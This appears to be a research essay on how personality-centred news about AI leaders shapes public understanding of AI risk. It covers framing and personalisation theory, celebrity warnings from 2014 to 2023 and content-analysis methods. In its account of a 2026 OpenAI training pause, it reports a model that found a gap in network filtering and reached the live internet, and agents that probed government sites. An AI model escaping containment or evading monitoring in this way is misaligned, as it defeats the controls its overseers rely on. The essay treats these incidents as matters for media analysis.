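# Personality-centred media coverage of AI and public understanding of AI risk

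## What personality-centred coverage is and how it might change what people understand

Personality-centred coverage is news that explains events mainly through the character, motives, rivalries or statements of named individuals. In news about artificial intelligence (AI), these are usually company heads and famous scientists. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei runs its rival Anthropic. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 and has warned about the technology ever since.

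Critics of this coverage say it crowds out better explanations of AI risk. AI risk ranges from fraud and software accidents to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Technical explanations cover how developers build, train, test and contain AI systems. Institutional explanations cover the rules, boards, reviews, regulators and courts that govern the companies, and structural explanations cover forces that act on every company, such as competition, investment and concentrated control of computing power. The critics' claim can mean that attention to leaders leaves less room for these explanations in the news (textual displacement) or in the minds of the audience (audience displacement). Most of the theory behind this claim comes from research on television news and election campaigns, and it needs some adjustment to apply to AI companies.

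### Frames

Much of that research uses the definition in Entman's *Framing* (1993). Entman says that to frame an event is to pick out parts of it and raise their salience, making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. This favours a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge those involved, and what to do about it. His example is American foreign news during the cold war. Reporters treated certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors, and presented American support for the other side as the solution.

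The best-known demonstration that framing matters is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they described the safe option as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble, but only 22 per cent did when they described the same option as one in which 400 people would die.

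The two descriptions of the safe option contain the same facts, but news stories about AI rarely do. A profile of Altman and an article on network security contain different facts, so readers who come away from them with different opinions may have learned different things. Entman allows for this, since he holds that leaving out an explanation can matter as much as including one, because many readers have no other source for it. But he also warns that a frame in a text may not influence its audience. People interpret what they read through ideas they already hold, so someone convinced that billionaires' vanity drives the technology industry can see a clash of egos in a dry report about a board committee.

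Researchers distinguish episodic frames, which present a particular person or event, from thematic frames, which present general conditions, trends and causes. The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate social issues, compares them to a telephoto and a wide-angle lens in *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017). Episodic coverage need not be personal. A report on one failed safety test is episodic even if it names nobody, while an essay on how founders generally keep voting control of their companies is thematic even though it is about people.

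A contest frame presents events as a race or fight and directs attention to who is winning. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026 after a run of security incidents, Axios reported the news under the headline *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The contestants here are companies, so this frame can also work without personalities. The headline does not quite fit the report, which said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping and that the leading companies had all signed a joint letter about pacing their work.

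### Personalisation in political news

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether news has shifted its focus from parties to politicians. In *The personalization of mediated political communication*, Van Aelst, Sheafer and Stanyer (2012) reviewed this literature, attributed much of the disagreement to unclear definitions, and proposed distinguishing two kinds of personalization. Individualization is a shift of attention from parties and institutions to individual politicians, including their ideas, abilities and policies. The added attention may go to politicians in general or only to the top few. Privatization is a shift of attention from politicians' public roles to their private lives, including their families, hobbies and love lives.

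In coverage of AI, an article about Altman's decision to halt a training run is an example of individualization, and an article about his house is an example of privatization. Remarks about his character are harder to classify. In Van Aelst and colleagues' example of credibility, a leader may break a campaign promise, deceive a spouse, or deceive a spouse and then lie to Congress about it, and only the last is both a private and a political matter. A chief executive's honesty is a personal trait, but it also matters to corporate governance, because the board has to rely on what the executive tells it. Researchers would therefore overcount privatization if they put every remark about character in that category.

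The distinction also weakens the assumption that more people in the news must mean less substance. In Dutch election coverage, articles that featured politicians dealt with issues more than articles that focused on parties did. There is also no settled trend towards personal news. Among the studies in the review, one found that the private lives of British prime ministers rose from about 1 per cent of their coverage in 1945 to 8 per cent under Tony Blair. Another found no significant trend in Israeli newspapers' attention to candidates' personal lives over sixteen campaigns, and a comparison of six west European countries found a clear move towards individual politicians only in the Netherlands. German studies found little change because candidates for chancellor had dominated election news all along. The German case matters for AI because finding many leaders in the news at one point in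 time does not show that they have displaced other coverage.

Personality-centred coverage is distinct from coverage that depends too much on industry sources, though critics often conflate the two. A reporter can repeat a company's technical report almost word for word without mentioning its chief executive. Another can write an intimate portrait of a founder from court records, former employees and estranged friends, without using anything from the company. Heavy use of company material lets the company choose the facts, including technical and institutional ones, whereas a focus on personalities narrows the kinds of causes a story considers, whoever supplied the facts. Researchers have counted the industry voices in AI news, but those counts do not measure how personal the coverage is.

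### Iyengar's experiments on responsibility

The main evidence that a focus on individuals changes what audiences think comes from the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991). He showed people recorded television news that varied in how it covered one issue. Some saw an episodic report, for instance on a particular poor family, and others saw a thematic report on trends and background. He then asked them what caused the problem and who should deal with it, and recorded whether they held individuals or society responsible. He supported the experiments with correlational work and a content analysis, which codes a sample of news by fixed rules.

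According to a later summary by the communication researchers Springer and Harwood, viewers of thematic reports blamed society, citing failed government programmes, the political climate and economic conditions. Viewers of episodic reports on poverty were more likely to hold the poor themselves responsible. Iyengar (1996) later concluded in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* that because television relied systematically on episodic reports, viewers attributed poverty and terrorism to the acts of private individuals and overlooked what political leaders had done or failed to do.

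Later research has both supported and complicated this. Springer and Harwood predicted that thematic messages about social welfare would produce less support for abolishing government programmes, because they present a collective problem, but judged that the earlier findings only somewhat supported the prediction. In *Framing Persuasive Appeals* (2008), Kimberly Gross tested newspaper-style arguments against mandatory minimum prison sentences. The thematic version persuaded readers more, but the story of one prisoner stirred stronger feelings, which also moved opinion, so a personal story can have opposing effects on readers. *Navigating a Diverse Paradigm* (McLeod, Choung and colleagues, 2022) describes a fragmented field in which researchers may apply a frame to different kinds of textual unit. A result about a whole report therefore does not show what changing only the headline would do.

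Even if Iyengar's results are sound, they may not hold for stories about Altman or Musk. His episodic reports often featured people who suffer from a problem. A viewer who blames a jobless man for mass unemployment is probably wrong about the cause, since the man did not set interest rates or close the factory. AI company leaders decide what to build and when to release it, so a reader who holds them partly responsible for the results may be right. Iyengar complained that episodic news hid the connection between problems and leaders' decisions. Coverage of company leaders could show that connection, though it could still leave out the role of governments. His book also covers powerful people, in a chapter on the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran. But the results people cite against personal news are those on poverty, which concern poor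 people rather than leaders.

Iyengar recorded whom viewers held responsible, while critics of AI coverage worry about what people understand. Someone may assign responsibility sensibly and still have no idea how a training run works or why a company might be slow to stop one.

As a rough test, an individual belongs in the explanation of an event if a different person in the same job would have acted differently. A story about character gives the wrong cause if any successor would face the same rivals, investors and rules and do much the same.

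### One event in four versions

Reporters could cover OpenAI's pause of September 2026 in many ways. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet during training. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) attributed this to a configuration error. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. News of the wider pause came out within a week of the incident, and on 23 October the company said it had resumed training.

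A personal version of the story begins with Altman, who had just written on social media that a July incident, in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI startup Hugging Face, was still the worst the company had seen. It presents the pause as evidence of his caution, or of his wish to look cautious compared with Amodei. It treats his judgement as the cause and better leadership as the remedy.

The technical version of the story begins with the training run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model was working on a search task and should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed in its safety argument that the model could not get to the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. In this version, the cause is a faulty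 barrier and a model able to find the fault, and the engineering remedy is to close the gap, deliberately attack the system to look for others, and only then resume training. When OpenAI restarted training, it barred all internet access.

A reporter writing the institutional version would ask who had the authority to start the run and who could stop it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI wrote these rules itself. Eight days after the incident, it published a further proposal. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced run of reinforcement learning, the kind of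 training that rewards a model for success at tasks. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. In this version of the story, the problem is a process that let a run go ahead on a false assumption, and the remedy is stricter review, perhaps by someone outside the company.

The structural version focuses on the competitive disadvantage of pausing. OpenAI said that stopping had hurt its competitive position and that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models outran its ability to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, citing what happens when one developer pauses by itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra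 model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Governments compete too, and days after the incident President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be putting on the brakes while it led China. If these pressures are the cause, replacing a chief executive or a network filter will not remove them, so the remedy has to bind several companies or countries.

None of the four versions is false, and they are consistent with one another. If someone else ran OpenAI, the gap in the filter would remain, and the company would still lose something by stopping. But a different leader might change whether the company pauses, for how long, and how much it tells the public. The leader's personality matters here because OpenAI's framework gives its leadership the power to reject safety advice. A profile of Altman would teach readers something about AI governance if it mentioned this power and the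 board committee above it, but not if it covered only his temperament.

Actual reports mixed the versions. The Associated Press story by Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, drew heavily on OpenAI's own statements and named Altman in a single sentence near the end. Condon also described pressure from lawmakers, quoted Trump on China and reported responses from two federal agencies. The story is a fair example of news that relies on a company without being about a personality. Editors then gave the same reporting a different emphasis. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* carried the AP story with a photograph of Altman as its lead image, while Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI halts AI training over rouge agents* (2026) used a picture of the OpenAI logo. When training resumed, KSL's *OpenAI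 resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* opened with "Sam Altman-led OpenAI", a label that added nothing to the explanation. A count of how often Altman appears would include both the photograph and the label. It is doubtful that either changes what a reader believes about the pause, and a count cannot show whether it does.

A focus on personalities does not explain every confusion in the same coverage. Condon's headline placed the pause after OpenAI's agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, but OpenAI's incident report tied the pause to the separate event of 20 September, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) pointed out. Someone who read only the headline could easily get the cause wrong for reasons unrelated to Altman.

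### Four links in the displacement claim

The displacement claim is a chain of four smaller claims, and evidence for one is often offered as if it proved the rest.

Leaders are prominent in AI news. A content analysis can establish this by counting their names, quotations and pictures, and the headlines that mention them. Coders also need to record how prominent each appearance is, because a chief executive named in the headline is more noticeable than one named in the twentieth paragraph.

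Testing whether personality-centred coverage leaves less space for other explanations requires a comparison between periods or outlets. Coders need to record technical, institutional and structural content separately from the presence of a leader. If they label each story either "leader" or "structure", the method itself will create the appearance of displacement, because a story like Condon's contains both. But recording what is present is not enough, since Entman's advice implies that a stray sentence about competition does not challenge a frame that the rest of the article supports. Coders therefore also have to judge how much each element contributes to the story's explanation.

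Text analysis cannot show that audiences adopt a story's personal account of an event. To test this, researchers have to give comparable readers different stories about the event and then ask them why it happened. Surveys can show that people know or distrust a leader, but not that news stories led them to explain AI through that leader. Experiments on AI risk stories exist, but they do not always vary whether the story includes a person.

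Personality-centred coverage can reduce understanding of AI risk, but testing this requires a measure of understanding. Level of worry is unsuitable because a frightened reader may be well or badly informed. After the September pause, a reasonable test would be whether readers could say what had failed, who was able to stop the training, and why a company might hesitate to stop. The choice of comparison matters as much as the measure. A profile of Altman will probably teach less than a thorough article on network controls, but it may teach more than no article at all, and some readers who open a story because of a famous name would otherwise have read nothing about AI that day.

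Each of these claims can be true even if the next is false. AI leaders may appear often in the news while structural reporting also grows. Structural reporting may shrink without changing readers' beliefs if few people read it in the first place. And readers may adopt an explanation centred on individuals that is correct.

### Share and volume

The claim that other explanations lose space is the easiest to get wrong, because "less" can refer to a share of the news or to an amount of it. Suppose a set of outlets publishes 100 stories on AI in a month, 30 of them structural. The next month the outlets run the same mix and add 40 stories about leaders. The structural share is now 30 out of 140, or 21 per cent. It has fallen by almost a third, and no structural story has gone missing. Other changes can produce a similar fall:

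| What the outlets do | All stories | Structural stories | Structural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Add 40 leader stories | 140 | 30 | 21% |
| Replace 40 stories, in proportion, with leader stories | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| Add 50 leader stories and 10 structural ones | 160 | 40 | 25% |

Reporting is lost to displacement only in the replacement case. In the last row, structural journalism has grown by a third, although its share has shrunk. Shares alone would show a decline in all three cases.

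In real coverage, too, the number of items of one kind can rise without their share rising. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The number of sentences that described AI in human terms, as something that thinks or speaks, rose from 190 to 1,011. Their share of all sentences about AI fell from 3.22 to 2.33 per cent, because AI coverage as a whole grew faster. Similarly, the German election studies found that articles about the main candidates became more numerous, but only because there was more campaign coverage overall.

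Share is still a useful measure because it affects what a casual reader sees. Someone who reads ten AI stories a month, picked more or less at random, would see three structural ones at the starting point and about two after the 40 leader stories are added, even though the outlets cut nothing. A specialist who searches for structural reporting finds as much of it as before.

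## Warnings from famous people, 2014 to 2023

Famous people can push other explanations of AI risk out of the news only if the news already carries some, and in early 2014 it seems to have carried few. Over the next nine years, AI risk became an ordinary news subject, mostly through warnings from people whom readers knew for other reasons. Many of the people who had built the leading systems did not join them until 2023.

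### Musk, Hawking and Gates

According to *Worries Musk*, a compilation of Guardian articles from 2014, Musk told CNBC that June that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on a technology that might turn out badly, as in the *Terminator* films, rather than to make a return. In August he suggested on Twitter that AI could be "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*. In the same tweet he recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described how a machine more capable than people might escape their control.

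Elon Musk made his best-known remark about AI on 24 October 2014, while answering an audience question at an aerospace conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research group, printed his answer at length in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*. Musk said that if he had to guess at our biggest existential threat, it was "probably" AI. He was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, perhaps at both the national and the international level. He then compared AI developers to the man in stories who summons a demon, sure that he can control it.

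Headlines about Elon Musk's warning repeated his demon metaphor but left out that he was guessing. TIME published Kedmey's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014), and Live Science's headline omitted his "probably". The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* opened by comparing Musk to Tony Stark, the inventor who becomes Iron Man in the films, and told readers that when such a pioneer worries, "the world listens". Despite this focus on Musk himself, the article also reported his call for governments to begin regulating AI, so a story built around a celebrity could still include an institutional proposal.

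In an interview broadcast on 2 December 2014, the BBC asked the physicist Stephen Hawking about an upgrade to the system he used to speak, which relied on a basic form of AI. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quoted his reply that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said such a machine would redesign itself at an ever faster rate, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The article also included the views of Rollo Carpenter, the creator of a chatbot called Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for a decently long time and thought nobody could know whether a smarter machine would help us, ignore us or destroy us. Reports elsewhere again made comparisons with films, and the Philippine news site Rappler likened Hawking's scenario to the *Terminator* series.

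Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also warned about AI in a question-and-answer session on Reddit in January 2015. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which he thought could be good, and then a few decades later to become intelligent enough to be a concern. He wrote that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

Hawking's reason is the first step of an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good had published in 1965. A machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could then do the same. This does not explain why the result would be dangerous. Bostrom argued in his book that a machine pursuing almost any goal will do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off, so it may work against people without any malice. Readers could find the conclusion in the headlines and Good's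 step in Hawking's reason, but they had to read Bostrom's book for his explanation of the danger.

### How a warning spreads

In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk framework to explain why some dangers alarm the public while others, which specialists rate as worse, do not. People rarely meet a hazard directly. They learn of it through "amplification stations", such as scientists, reporters, government agencies, campaigners or friends, each of which can strengthen or weaken the signal. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015) describes individuals in this role as passing on a small and often biased part of the available information. The public's reaction then has effects of its own, such as lost trust, higher insurance costs or demands for regulation, which can also become news.

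The experiment in that paper shows the process on a small scale. The researchers gave one person information about the benefits and harms of triclosan, an antibacterial agent. That person passed it on to a second, and so on down chains of ten people. The messages became shorter and less accurate as they were passed on. People's sense of how dangerous the substance was was better preserved, because they reshaped what they had heard to fit what they already thought. A headline writer dropped Musk's "probably" in a similar way, but in a single step.

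"Amplification" is slightly misleading because it suggests exaggeration. Stations can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, and the framework provides no way to tell which they have amplified. Researchers still apply the framework to AI. In *Where Risk Travels*, Yao and Xi (2026) used it in a survey of 811 generative AI users in mainland China to study how their sense of risk from AI's false statements related to their views of the media and the government.

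In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, Neri and Cozman (2020) applied the framework to the celebrity warnings. They collected Twitter posts about AI from 2007 to 2018 to find when users began to associate AI with risk to a significant extent, and which kinds of risk they had in mind. Users mostly associated AI with existential risk, and this association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. Neri and Cozman attributed it to experts taking public positions rather than to any disaster.

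This is unusual, because public fear of a technology often follows an accident, as fear of nuclear power followed Chernobyl. Automated systems had already had accidents by 2014. Trading algorithms contributed to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and in August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital placed a large number of unintended orders (Neri and Cozman cite reports on both). But neither accident gave AI the reputation for danger that it acquired after a few public remarks in late 2014. The amplified risk also had the secondary effects that the framework predicts, including, according to Neri and Cozman, new companies and institutes and a White House policy initiative.

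The dates of the tweets are consistent with the claim that experts caused the change, but they don't establish it. Musk's appearance at MIT and Hawking's interview both fell in the last quarter of 2014, but Bostrom's book had come out that summer. Neri and Cozman acknowledge that they would need a network analysis to reconstruct how the idea spread from one user to the next. Their "experts" are also a mixed group. The references include two reports of Hawking's warnings and an interview with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. The change would be a case of science communication if experts like Russell moved opinion, but closer to an effect of fame if those like Hawking did.

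### What tweets leave out

People who post about AI are not a representative sample of the public. In *Tweeting AI*, Manikonda and Kambhampati analysed over two million tweets from more than 40,000 users, or about fifty each. For the general users, they started with the hashtags #ai and #artificialintelligence and added others that often appeared beside them. Only someone already interested in the subject labels a post that way. A warehouse worker who complains about the new scheduling software will probably not add a hashtag, and people who read the news without posting do not appear in the data.

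A tweet is also poor evidence of belief. Many users who posted the words "biggest existential threat" in October 2014 may have been sharing a headline, whether or not they agreed with it. Neri and Cozman were therefore partly measuring how the coverage circulated. Their study is good evidence about public conversation but provides little evidence on whether readers came to explain AI risk as Musk and Hawking did.

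Surveys from the same years suggest that the wider public had other concerns too. The Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then a research group at Oxford, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults in June 2018. After four years of celebrity warnings, a sizeable minority of 12 per cent expected machines able to do nearly all human work to have extremely bad effects, possibly human extinction. Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Warin (2025), in *Balancing risks and benefits*, examined two surveys of about a thousand people each, from 2018 and 2021, alongside some 7.5 million tweets. They found steady concern about the risks of AI. One of their main examples was the dehumanisation of services, a worry more about places such as call centres and hospitals than about human extinction.

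### From the newspapers to policy papers

The warnings also reached governments. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) calls the people who gave them "expanding experts": intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs with undeniable expertise in one field who speak with authority about another. Galanos built a chronology of their statements in the press between 2014 and 2018 and traced the statements' impact on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Most of the people missing from these debates were experts in AI.

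In a later doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) describes the missing specialists more specifically as those who do the daily technical work of writing code, calibrating software and adjusting how algorithms and robots work together. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, was one who did speak up. In 2017 he dismissed Musk's call to regulate AI as an existential threat as nonsensical, arguing that nobody could foresee the scenario the rules were meant to prevent.

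Galanos's interviews give some reason to doubt that more specialists would have made the debate more sober. The 25 British-based specialists in the thesis knew how the systems worked, but they also had an interest in how the public saw them. They complained that hype could harm their research, since people would expect or fear more than they could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to make slightly exaggerated promises to win funding.

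A chronology can show that a policy document followed a warning and took up the same theme, but it is harder to establish whether the warning changed the policy. For example, the White House's National Science and Technology Council discussed superintelligent machines in its 2016 report on the future of AI but concluded that such long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy.

"Expanding experts" also leaves open what AI researchers themselves believed. On 24 May 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a group founded in 2014 to work on large-scale risks from technology, published Krakovna's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*. Krakovna complained that the media focused relentlessly on Musk, Hawking and Gates, and directed readers to a review of prominent researchers' views by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander included only professors at good universities with highly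 cited papers and respected scientists in industry, all of them working on AI or machine learning.

Alexander found that believers in AI risk and sceptics recommended almost the same thing. Both thought that a few bright people should start on the preliminary problems, but that nobody should panic or ban research. If he was right, the press presented a contest between prophets and scoffers who disagreed little about what to do.

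His review cannot show how common either view was, because he included only researchers who had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity or extreme risk. The institute that publicised it also wanted the risks taken seriously. Still, the review qualifies Galanos's account, because some specialists on both sides had been talking about extreme risk, and readers in 2015 could find their opinions on a blog.

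### The spring of 2023

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the same institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. The letter had over 50,000 signatures in less than two months, but the companies did not pause. It came more than three years before the slowdown calls of September 2026. The institute gave a structural explanation for its concern, that laboratories were "locked in an out-of-control race" to build AI systems, and a technical one, that nobody, including the systems' creators, could understand, predict or reliably control them. Reuters headlined its report with the words "Elon Musk and others urge AI pause".

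Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May 2023, through an interview in The New York Times. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and added that the company had acted very responsibly. In the short term, he feared a flood of false text and images and the loss of jobs. In the longer term, he feared machines more intelligent than people, which he no longer thought were thirty to fifty years or more away.

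Hinton does not fit the pattern of the expanding expert, since he had helped to make neural networks work, whereas Hawking knew no more about them than many other physicists did. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos connects Hinton's warnings to a change inside the field. Neural network researchers had long avoided the term "artificial intelligence", partly for fear of raising unrealistic expectations, and Hinton's return to it helped the public to see their work and AI as the same thing. News coverage still centred on Hinton himself. His revised estimate of how soon machines might overtake people was the only part of the news that informed readers about the risk, but an old scientist quitting his job made a stronger story.

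The third event took place on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released its *Statement on AI Risk* (2023). The statement is one sentence long. It calls for the world to make mitigating the risk of human extinction from AI a priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included Hinton, Gates, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts and public figures shared that concern.

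The sentence gives no cause or mechanism, and no remedy beyond "mitigating". Because it was so brief, people who disagreed about all of these could sign it, but reporters had little to report except the names. In this case, the focus on individuals was built into the document before any journalist saw it. The sentence also succeeded in reaching governments. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament.

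The signatures of company heads also changed what the public could learn from the warnings. In 2014 the best-known people giving warnings were outsiders or, in Musk's case, an investor. By May 2023 the people warning of extinction included the heads of leading AI companies, whose own decisions affected the risk, although the sentence they signed mentions no company.

### Why people signed the pause letter

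Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked some of the letter's early signatories what they had meant by signing (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. The group included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives, on five continents.

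Almost none of them signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". A large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. They signed because they wanted AI development to slow down and wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, hoped the letter would give companies some cover for being cautious.

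Their reasons were largely the kinds that critics of personality-centred coverage say are missing from the news. Some were technical. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called releasing systems that nobody understood "bad engineering" and asked listeners to imagine a railway run on the motto "move fast and break things". Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, said that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge does not put one up and let the public try it. Phillip Isola of MIT gave a structural reason, attributing the haste to competition, to "market and evolutionary forces" as well as money. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought a pause unlikely partly because companies did not trust each other to stop. Others talked about fraud, propaganda, lost jobs, badly paid data workers and the power of a few firms. None thought AI could be left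 entirely to the free market.

Struckman and Kupiec write that most signatories received almost no attention in news coverage, and that only a few public figures, such as Musk and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, entered public consciousness, while everyone else became a generic "letter supporter". This is the students' impression, since they did not count articles. They also admit that their sample is biased. About a quarter of those they approached replied, and people with complicated reasons for signing may have been the keenest to explain themselves.

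A famous signatory could also offer serious reasons. Tegmark, one of the campaign's best-known faces, gave a structural explanation for the speed of AI development in a long podcast interview a month after the letter. He blamed competition between companies and countries, and called these pressures Moloch, after the monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*.

### Distortion or a place on the agenda

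One reading of these nine years is that fame distorted the issue. On this view, reporters went to people whose authority came from other fields, headline writers picked the most frightening phrase, and coverage reduced a long list of problems to the question of whether machines would kill everyone. In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues examined a version of this complaint, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI systems, is among its best-known proponents. In a post that Galanos quotes, she said she was worried not about machines taking over the world but about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the AI community".

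Such critics thought the public was missing problems like the one Joy Buolamwini documented in her 2017 MIT thesis. She tested face-analysis systems and found that they worked poorly on people with darker skin, especially women. She had measured this fault in working products, while Hawking was speculating about a machine that did not exist.

The other reading is that fame drew attention to an argument that general newspapers had largely ignored since Good's paper appeared in 1965. Hawking's interview gave them a reason to cover it. In The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, an academic used his remark to discuss whether thinking machines could take over. The BBC radio programme *The Inquiry* did much the same. In *Should We Fear Artificial Intelligence?*, Calo introduced his interview for the programme with Hawking's warning, then promised expert witnesses on the threat and the opportunities.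 Some signatories of the 2023 letter relied on this effect. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist who thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, told Struckman and Kupiec that its main signatories gave it a chance of public impact.

People on this side also dispute that existential risk has had too much attention. *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Why We Should Pay Attention*, written after ChatGPT's release, argues that public discussion of AI often raises concerns but rarely focuses on existential risk. This can be true even if Neri and Cozman are right, because they described which risks people on Twitter associated with AI, mostly before ChatGPT. Extinction can dominate discussion of AI's dangers and still be a small part of all discussion of AI, most of which concerns products, jobs and money.

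The evidence from 2014 and 2015 favours the second reading. If there was little coverage of AI risk beforehand, Musk and Hawking can hardly have displaced much of it, and some of the articles they prompted explained more than the two men had. But the attention they won went mainly to the prospect of a machine slipping out of control, and much less to who would build it, under what rules and in competition with whom. Neither Twitter data nor a chronology of famous statements can show whether reporting on those questions rose, fell or stayed the same after October 2014.

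The case for distortion is stronger in 2023, because reporters who led with Musk had other explanations available that reporters in 2014 largely lacked. The pause letter described a race between companies and the opacity of their models. Hundreds of specialists had signed it, and the students who wrote to some of them got answers within weeks. By 2018 Musk was already a familiar enough figure in British articles about AI for researchers to count his mentions.

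Writers still use a celebrity to introduce what experts think about AI risk. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), published ten years after Alexander's review, presents a panel of five experts' answers for general readers, and it introduces the "godfather of AI" in its opening lines.

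## Who is named and quoted in AI news

In 2018, about one in eight British news articles on AI mentioned Elon Musk, according to a content analysis of six outlets by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Researchers have since counted sources, topics, tone and risks in AI news from many countries. Most wanted to know whether industry leads the coverage or whether reporters exaggerate what AI can do. Few asked how often the news explains events through individual leaders, so their results are only indirect evidence on that question.

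### What coders count

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. To select articles with AI as a central topic, it included only those whose title or first paragraph dealt with AI. This rule would exclude a long profile of a technology executive that first mentioned AI in its tenth paragraph.

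Researchers then write coding rules, a set of questions to answer about each article. Vicsek and colleagues used 40 variables, including which benefits and drawbacks of AI each article mentioned and what kinds of people it cited. Three graduate students practised on examples before coding the sample.

Two careful readers can still disagree, especially on a question such as whether a story is "about" a person. Researchers therefore have coders label some of the same articles separately and calculate Krippendorff's alpha:

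α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 articles has a company leader as its subject. Both answer yes for 5 articles and no for 85, and they split on the other 10, with each answering yes for 5. They agree 90 per cent of the time, but nine-tenths of all their answers are "no", so two answers drawn at random would differ only about 18 per cent of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.18, or about 0.45, well below the 0.80 that researchers usually want. The coders agree on the many articles that plainly have nothing to do with a leader, but on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them thought were about a leader. The students who coded for Vicsek and colleagues generally scored above 0.80.

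A person can appear in an article in several ways. An article on Microsoft's profits may mention Sam Altman in passing. An article on a copyright dispute may quote him, which gives him some influence over how readers see the dispute. A profile is about him, even if he refused to talk to the reporter. A search for his name returns all three articles without distinguishing between them.

### Industry voices

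The usual starting point is still a British study, *An Industry-Led Debate*, in which Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI coverage. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. Reporters often presented AI as a solution to public problems and rarely asked whether it was the best one.

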